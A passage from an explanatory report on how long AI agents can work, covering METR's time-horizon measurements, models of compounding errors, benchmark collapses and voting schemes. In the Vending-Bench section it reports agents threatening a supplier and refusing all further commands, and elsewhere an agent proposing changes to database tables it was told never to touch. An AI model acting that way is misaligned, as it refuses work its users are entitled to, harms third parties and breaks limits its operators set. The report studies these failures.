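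From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 there were nearly eight doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months.

The last interval is so wide because the suite was running out of hard tasks. To estimate where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. By Cotra's count, 19 of the software engineering tasks were supposed to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once, and four of them reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, weeks after the suite's release. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

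METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are for work that a program can check. Models did worse on a few new tasks that call for judgment.

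A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. But not all of this drop in doubling time reflects a sudden acceleration in 2026. The original paper's seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is closer to the rate since 2023.

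### How good are the human times?

All of these results depend on how long the tasks take people. If the human times are wrong, so are the horizons.

METR thinks its measured times are probably too long in one respect. The people it hires have never seen the material before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A professional doing similar work in an ordinary job knows the code and the colleagues who wrote it, and might finish a two-hour task from the suite in much less time.

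METR's task times may also be too short, because they leave out people's failed attempts. Suppose three people try a task, two finish in four hours, and the third gives up after ten. METR records four hours, although the third person would have needed more than ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Leaving them out also makes the comparison between people and agents uneven, because agents' failures still count against them.

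These problems affect measured times, but METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks in the January suite and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Estimates were most common for the longest tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the other 26 had estimates. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too. Long tasks are hard to time because testing four people on a week-long task takes a month of skilled labour, and some of them will fail.

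METR's scale for the longest tasks consists largely of human estimates of how long the work would take, and people are thought to be bad at making such estimates. METR could test their accuracy by collecting estimates for tasks that people had also completed and comparing them with the actual times. Neither METR's page on its method nor its January announcement includes such a comparison. It would not have been very informative for the longest tasks, where it matters most, because only five tasks above eight hours were timed.

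The direction of the error may be surprising. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that experts put at 40 hours, and people would really need 80. The agent's true horizon is 80 hours, so the planning fallacy would make it look *less* capable than it is. In general, if people need *c* times as long as the recorded times for every task, then

true horizon = *c* × reported horizon.

Multiplying all the task times by *c* moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. Every model's horizon changes by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same, but the models reached each length log₂(*c*) doubling times earlier than METR estimated.

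Software projects overran by 30–40% on average in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, which gives some idea of how large *c* could be. If the error were 35%, a reported horizon of 40 hours should be 54 hours, and at the current pace models would have reached any given horizon about a month and a half earlier than reported.

Even an unbiased expert could cause a larger error by giving the most likely time. When durations are lognormal, their geometric mean is close to the median, but for tasks that vary as much as those in Trietsch and Baker's records, the most likely time is only about half the median. That would put *c* at about 1.9 and the true horizon at 76 hours. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people on the same task and found that it moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is a big error in hours, but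 it equals only a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

METR's experts may not underestimate, because they are estimating someone else's working hours and have no deadline to meet or project to get approved. If they are like the observers in Buehler's experiments, who overestimated how long other people would take, the long tasks take less time than estimated and the measured horizons are too high.

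An error in task lengths changes the doubling time if it affects only the long tasks, but not if it affects all tasks by the same factor. Suppose the reported horizon rises from 5 hours to 40 in 10.8 months, which is three doublings at 3.6 months each. Suppose also that the 5-hour tasks have measured times and the 40-hour tasks have estimated ones. If the 40-hour tasks would really take people 80 hours, the horizon doubled four times and the true doubling time is 2.7 months. If they would take 20 hours, the horizon doubled only twice and the true doubling time is 5.4 months. Such errors matter more as the share of tasks with estimated times grows.

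ErnestScribbler's results are fairly reassuring about the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong.

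*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found similar problems outside METR's suite when it applied the method to an online collection of mathematical programming problems. The method was useful for ranking models, but the horizons depended on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task, so the paper treats them as summaries of one benchmark. METR likewise expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. "About a working week" is therefore a rough figure for certain software tasks, and it would be unwise to plan a project around the difference between 30 hours and 60.

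### Does twice as long mean equally harder?

In fitting its curve, METR assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, based on which students got which questions right. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions, and the increase in difficulty can vary from one doubling of human time to the next.

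The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI in METR's suite is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

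Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on task families they had not used for fitting, and their estimates did better than the METR-style baseline on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate was outside METR's original confidence interval. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for GPT-4-era systems more than the recent ones, and they do not challenge the exponential trend.

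Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't involve converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. They matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even in the range where its minutes are misleading.

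The flat stretch is more worrying because something similar could happen with longer tasks. The reanalysis only covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond that. If a month-long task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a week-long one, a slight improvement could multiply the horizon several times. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall even while models kept improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relationship between time and difficulty alongside the horizons, which seems sensible for any suite with longer tasks.

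There is some reason to expect the relationship to change for long tasks, because people can split them up more easily. Cotra points out that several people could not usefully share the debugging of one failing test, since each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Cotra wonders whether the time horizon becomes less meaningful as a concept once tasks take several weeks. A colleague at METR has suggested using the calendar time a large team would need, so that a long list of separate jobs would not count as one long task.

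### The suggestion of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) thought the exponential trend was already ending. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. This curve looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off at twice its height at that point. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

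This implied a fairly low ceiling. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was at about 100 minutes in early June, it would level off at around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But this error is calculated in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a three-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon, and the last few models largely determine the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

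Later models exceeded the 200-minute ceiling. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite, though the confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Its confidence interval was very wide, but the lower bound of 5.3 hours is still well above 200 minutes. A working week is about twelve times the ceiling, a larger factor than any plausible error in the human times.

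Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. They argue that the first curve was levelling off when the second took over, which made overall progress look like a single exponential. Their fit places the inflection points in November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning, so rapid growth in early 2026 is not evidence against their proposal.

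The model implies that growth should have started to slow by now, because an S-curve's percentage growth rate has halved by the inflection point. The data are ambiguous. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, while in January METR found 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024. The tasks have also changed since January, and the last time METR changed them, the doubling time moved by about a fifth. There is no sign of a plateau, but a modest slowdown since the summer would be hard to detect.

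METR objects to S-curves in general because their early part looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 200 minutes, but it also means that a good exponential fit can't rule out a later plateau. Ge and colleagues could still be right that continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs, because the breakthroughs may have kept coming.

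## Do an AI agent's errors compound as a task gets longer?

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The usual explanation is that every step carries a small risk of error, and over hundreds of steps these risks make failure nearly certain. The argument from large projects to AI relies on much the same idea, which is easy to put into a formula whose predictions researchers can test.

### The independent-error model

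Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance that it completes *n* steps is then

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*n*.

An agent that is 99% reliable on each step has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of completing 100 steps. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set *p*^*n* equal to 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives

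*n* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*).

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, that length rises to 693 steps. When errors are rare, this 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

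| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 99% |

At a debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this formula to language models on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't get back, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

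*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same two assumptions, a constant error rate and no self-correction, and reaches an optimistic conclusion. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step looks like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time. The next doubling takes another quarter of a percentage point, and the one after that an eighth. METR's time horizons can therefore grow exponentially even while gains on short tests shrink.

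LeCun and Sinha's group agree on the algebra, and differ over whether the error rate will keep falling. The formula can't settle that. It also leaves out repair, which is how a building with twenty faulty components still gets finished. If an agent makes errors at a rate *e* and later fixes a share *r* of them, only the rest count, and the 50% length becomes about

0.69 ÷ (*e* × (1 − *r*)).

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and any uncorrected error fails the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it fixes nine out of ten errors, that length rises to about 693 steps, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

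There are few good measurements of *r*. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports some for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on two tests with long exchanges and many tool calls. The model made errors in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. It recovered from 19% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. Fixing 19% of errors would increase the task length an agent can manage from 69 steps to just 85. The largest models probably do better, but these figures suggest that "no self-correction" was a fair approximation for a small one.

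### When models see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate is constant. They suspected that language models fail on long but simple problems because they make mistakes while carrying out a correct method, whereas critics had taken these failures as a sign that the models cannot reason. To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge.

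Each model had a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its value, add it to a running total and report the new total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to get at least 4.5% of steps wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step. Larger models stayed accurate much longer than smaller ones, although the task didn't require any extra knowledge they might have. The models could easily look up values or add two numbers, and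 most of their errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could be because a longer history is harder to work with, or because the mistakes in it lead to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the history of past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

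Both explanations were partly right. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, hardly declined. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the researchers put more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a page of wrong sums makes another wrong sum the most probable continuation.

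Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, though. Those results count a run as failed from its first mistake, and before that mistake the history contains no errors to copy. Self-conditioning matters only on tasks where an agent could still recover from an error, because it makes recovery less likely.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. This may be because their training rewards correct results rather than plausible continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Asking a non-reasoning model to think step by step did not remove the weakness, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

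Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. An 80% success rate over 2,176 steps is about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. The ranking is more than a year old, but the size of the improvement still matters for LeCun's argument. Reasoning makes a model write far more tokens before it answers, which according to that argument should have made the answers worse.

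Adding up numbers is very different from most real work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found something similar to self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text). These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which steps were wrong on such tasks.

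### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so testing the independent-error model on its data requires a version based on time instead of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested such a version, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate falls with task length as a radioactive sample decays with time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

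An agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

The constant-hazard model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, or 25%. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. He judged that the constant-hazard model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with only one number for each agent instead of two.

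A constant hazard fitted people less well. The people METR hired succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At that hazard, they should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on over 20%. Ord thought that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that the human data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

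### A falling hazard

The constant hazard lasted nine months as Ord's preferred explanation. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall in the course of a task. One can write it as

chance of success = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon. The shape, *k*, determines what happens to the hazard. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, and if *k* is below 1, it falls.

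The shape was below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up his earlier hypothesis. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but the shape was unlikely to fall below 1 for every model by chance. He puts it at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

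The table shows what this means for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| Hazard | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (shape 1) | 84% | 6% |
| Falling, AI agents (shape 0.6) | 74% | 20% |
| Falling, people (shape 0.37) | 66% | 31% |

For example, four to the power of 0.6 is 2.3, and 0.5^2.3 is 20%. An agent that succeeds on half of all 10-hour tasks would therefore succeed on about one in five 40-hour tasks, rather than the one in sixteen predicted by the independent-error model, which assumes a constant hazard. That model is too pessimistic about very long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. The agent would fail about a quarter of 2.5-hour tasks, where the model predicts 16%.

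The figure of 0.6 is approximate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives the range in Hamilton's analysis as 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models. At 0.9, the success rate on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon would be 9%, close to the rate expected under a constant hazard.

According to Ord, the hazard fell at every task length as models improved, but the shape of the decline in success rates with length barely changed. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* he notes that halving the hazard throughout a task doubles the horizon at every success rate. This fits METR's first results, in which the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. So newer agents seem to make fewer uncorrected errors of every kind, but there is little sign that their success rates now fall with length more like people's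 do.

### Recovery, or a mix of easy and hard tasks?

The hazard can fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. It might also fall because agents that survive the first few hours have understood the problem, set up their tools and learned to fix their mistakes.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 96% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 73% overall. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds on half of the easy ones and practically none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Fitting a single constant hazard to the one-hour result would give a prediction of less than 1% for 16-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group.

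Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since worked out how serious it is. If an agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a curve like METR's is consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. GPT-5 meets this condition, because its 80% horizon is 25 minutes and its 50% horizon is 137, a ratio of 18%. More data of the same kind would not show which is true, because each task appears at only one length.

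Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes over the course of a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a two-hour task as once on an equally difficult four-hour task, because both involve four hours at the same hazard. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should therefore have a 50% chance of succeeding twice in a row on a two-hour task. That chance is lower if the hazard falls within tasks, because the agent has to get through the dangerous early part twice, and higher if the hazard rises.

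Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs more than 600 times, varying the models, the selection of tasks and the weighting. The 95% confidence interval never lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. However, many of the intervals were wide, and the tests overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 600 independent tests would. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the intervals lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. When he compared all runs, this held for all five models in eight of twelve versions of the test.

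The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. On the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, it appeared in only three of the five strong models for which Zhao could compare runs from different batches. When he used only tasks with measured human times, it appeared in none of the ten strong models. If runs of the same task tend to fail together for some other reason, such as a fault in the test software, the hazard will seem to rise when it does not. The test also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task, but a ten-hour task could well be harder from the start. Settling this would take experiments that stop or extend the same task at several lengths.

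A manager who wants to know an agent's chances on a randomly chosen 40-hour task can mostly ignore whether the success rate comes from recovering from errors or from a mix of easy and hard tasks, because the rate is the same either way. But Hamilton's curves are not good evidence that agents get better at avoiding or repairing errors as they work. The gap between 0.6 and 0.37 also doesn't establish that people are better at this than agents, since METR's human data combine different people as well as different tasks.

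### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

Much useful work requires a success rate well above 50%, and the choice of curve greatly affects estimates at those rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. A shape of 0.6 implies about two minutes, and METR's curve, with the steepness it had for GPT-5, implies nine. A person with the same 50% horizon and a shape of 0.37 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 1.5 seconds, which is clearly wrong, since most professionals can reliably do a two-minute job. The curves fit the middle of the data fairly well but can't be trusted at such high success rates.

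Ord's comparison gave an even larger gap, with a 99% horizon 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. His main conclusion is that nobody knows which curve is right.

More data would narrow the gap only slowly, because it takes hundreds of runs to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 98% one.

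The same uncertainty affects forecasts of when reliable agents will arrive. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months and the hazard is constant, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length 22 months after they reached 50%. With a shape of 0.6, the gap would be 37 months.

### Runs that collapse

The independent-error model assumes that errors don't cluster, and an agent's success depends heavily on whether they do. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong. If the errors are independent, 37% of its 100-step runs contain none. If the same 1% comes in bursts of ten, a burst starts about once in 1,000 steps, and about 90% of the runs are free of errors. An agent whose errors come in bursts therefore completes far more tasks, but it makes more errors in the runs that fail.

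The best-known evidence that errors come in bursts is from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an Andon Labs test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The stronger models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it stopped managing the business properly after misreading a delivery schedule, forgetting an order or getting sidetracked by something irrelevant. The models rarely recovered from these failures.

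The Decoder, a technology news site, describes some of these collapses. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it, and sent a series of threats that ended with "ABSOLUTE FINAL ULTIMATE TOTAL QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION PREPARATION". Another agent refused all further commands because, it said, the business was dead and the matter was now for law enforcement to handle. The initial mistake in these cases was usually small, and a shopkeeper who made it would have lost a few days' sales.

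These were models from 2024 and early 2025, so their specific behavior is out of date. Andon Labs has since made the test harder. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a simulated year and have to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* puts a run at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer on the other tests he lists. An agent with an error rate of one in a thousand turns would complete 2,000 turns without a mistake only 14% of the time, but it doesn't need a perfect run, because most mistakes in running a vending machine lose little money. The published score is the average final balance over five runs, so a low score could mean that a model did poorly every time or that it did well four times and collapsed once.

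In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where agents break down as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The agents used websites, operated a computer, queried databases or controlled a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened the tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. In all four settings, success held up or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for the web and robot tasks and later for the other two.

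A slow decline followed by a sharp drop means that the later additions were riskier than the earlier ones. With a constant error rate, the biggest drop would come at the beginning. If each added subtask had an 80% chance of success, for example, the success rate would go from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%. The increase in risk would fit a rising hazard, but it could also result from how the researchers lengthened the tasks, since an extra subtask could add several steps and make it harder to keep track of the others.

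An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven categories. It attributed many to bad plans and many to forgetting, including cases where the agent could still see the instruction it forgot. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables in a database, and much later the agent suggests deleting an index from them while cleaning up. Two people who labelled the same 40 failures agreed only moderately well, so the exact proportions aren't reliable.

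Agents can also make mistakes long before those mistakes have any visible effect. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origins of 95 failures in systems where several agents work together. In the runs where they could measure it, the agents typically made the fatal error 18% of the way through, often as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and sometimes before the agents made the error. In nearly nine out of ten of those cases, the agents did nothing about it. Some noticed that they were repeating themselves and changed their next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

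The agents did not fully remove the error in any of the 95 runs. But the sample included only failed runs, and a run in which the agents had removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. An AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet had people check a subset of its annotations. Some failures had little to do with the agents' abilities. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

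*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) is a review based on 1,547 papers on long tasks. It concludes that the assumption that errors compound independently is a useful simple baseline for comparison, but that the evidence does not confirm it as a law. Some of the studies it discusses found warning signs in an agent's behaviour before it failed, which should not exist if each error were independent of what came before. Others found that failures were concentrated at one stage of the work. In coding tasks, for example, agents often found the right part of the program but failed to fix it.

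Chen and colleagues think long runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely, rather than showing a gentler version of the same decline, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers the derailment. They found no clear link in Vending-Bench between a collapse and the model running out of room for its history, so a larger memory alone may not prevent a collapse.

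## Can checking, splitting the work and using many agents stop errors from accumulating?

An agent that makes mistakes can still finish a long task if something catches them in time. The simplest method is to do every step several times and take a vote. Suppose three agents attempt the same step, each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

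3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

A hundred such steps succeed 97% of the time, compared with 37% for a single agent, but cost three times as much to run. With five agents, the success rate is 99.9%.

Independence is a big assumption, though, because three copies of one model learned from the same text and read the same instructions, so they may well make the same mistake. Suppose half of their errors are shared, so that all three make the same mistake on 0.5% of steps. Voting removes nearly all the other errors but none of these, so the success rate over 100 steps is only 60% with three voters and would be 61% with a thousand.

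How far voting helps therefore depends on how many errors are shared, and experiments on two similar puzzles gave very different answers.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, so every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

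Researchers at Cognizant, an IT company, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers. It got about 0.22% of moves wrong in preliminary tests, so on its own it would have an even chance of failing within 315 moves. Their method worked like this:

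1. Each agent makes one move. It sees the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns its own move and the new position. The next agent starts afresh from there.
2. Several agents attempt the same move. The system keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. The system throws out any answer that is badly formatted or too long. About one in ten of the very long answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the others.

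If an agent is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*).

At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, a margin of two votes would give a 0.6% chance of getting all million moves right, while a margin of three would give 99%. Each vote added to the margin lets the system handle about 450 times as many moves with the same reliability. Meyerson and colleagues projected that the whole run would cost about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move.

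Voting is so cheap because the work is finely divided. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves, only 11% of attempts would get every move right, and by the researchers' formula the run would cost about six times as much. With 10,000 moves per agent, it would cost about two billion times as much.

The errors were not perfectly independent. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds. Throwing out badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors, and the rest were too few to matter.

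This was about as favourable as a long task can be. The prompt gave the strategy, so no agent had to plan, and nearly all the moves were about equally easy. The position of the disks contained everything the next agent needed to know. Votes were easy to count because it was always clear whether two answers matched. The researchers also knew the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate before choosing the margin. Cognizant fairly describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan".

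The puzzle also has a much easier solution. An agent with ordinary tools would write a short program, reducing a million steps to a few dozen. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether reliability scales, not to find the best way to solve the puzzle. But many long, repetitive tasks have this kind of shortcut, so they can seem harder than they are when judged by their number of steps.

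### Steps on which most votes are wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one-move agents and voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of cells has *n* red checkers at one end, *n* blue ones at the other and a gap in the middle. The player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The agents again had the full strategy, and an answer again needed a three-vote lead.

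With 11 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes 143 moves, and OpenAI's o4-mini completed 76% of runs. It completed 16% with 12 checkers and none with 13, which takes 195 moves. Nearly the same method had completed a million moves of the other puzzle.

Most moves in Checkers Jumping were easy, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly, leaving out a checker from a long line of identical ones. Voting makes this kind of error more likely. If 40% of answers are right and the other 60% agree on the same wrong position, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when the winner must lead by three votes, and a 2% chance when it must lead by ten.

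An agent that makes one move with no memory of earlier ones also can't detect earlier mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, restores some of the context. When the one-move answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves in a row from both the current position and the one before it, and the vote uses these longer predictions. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With 13 checkers a side, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%.

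LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone, and it doesn't help when all the one-move answers make the same mistake. With 17 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2's answers all made the same mistake so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to compare 70 answers for each move. A 323-move solution then took about 43 million tokens.

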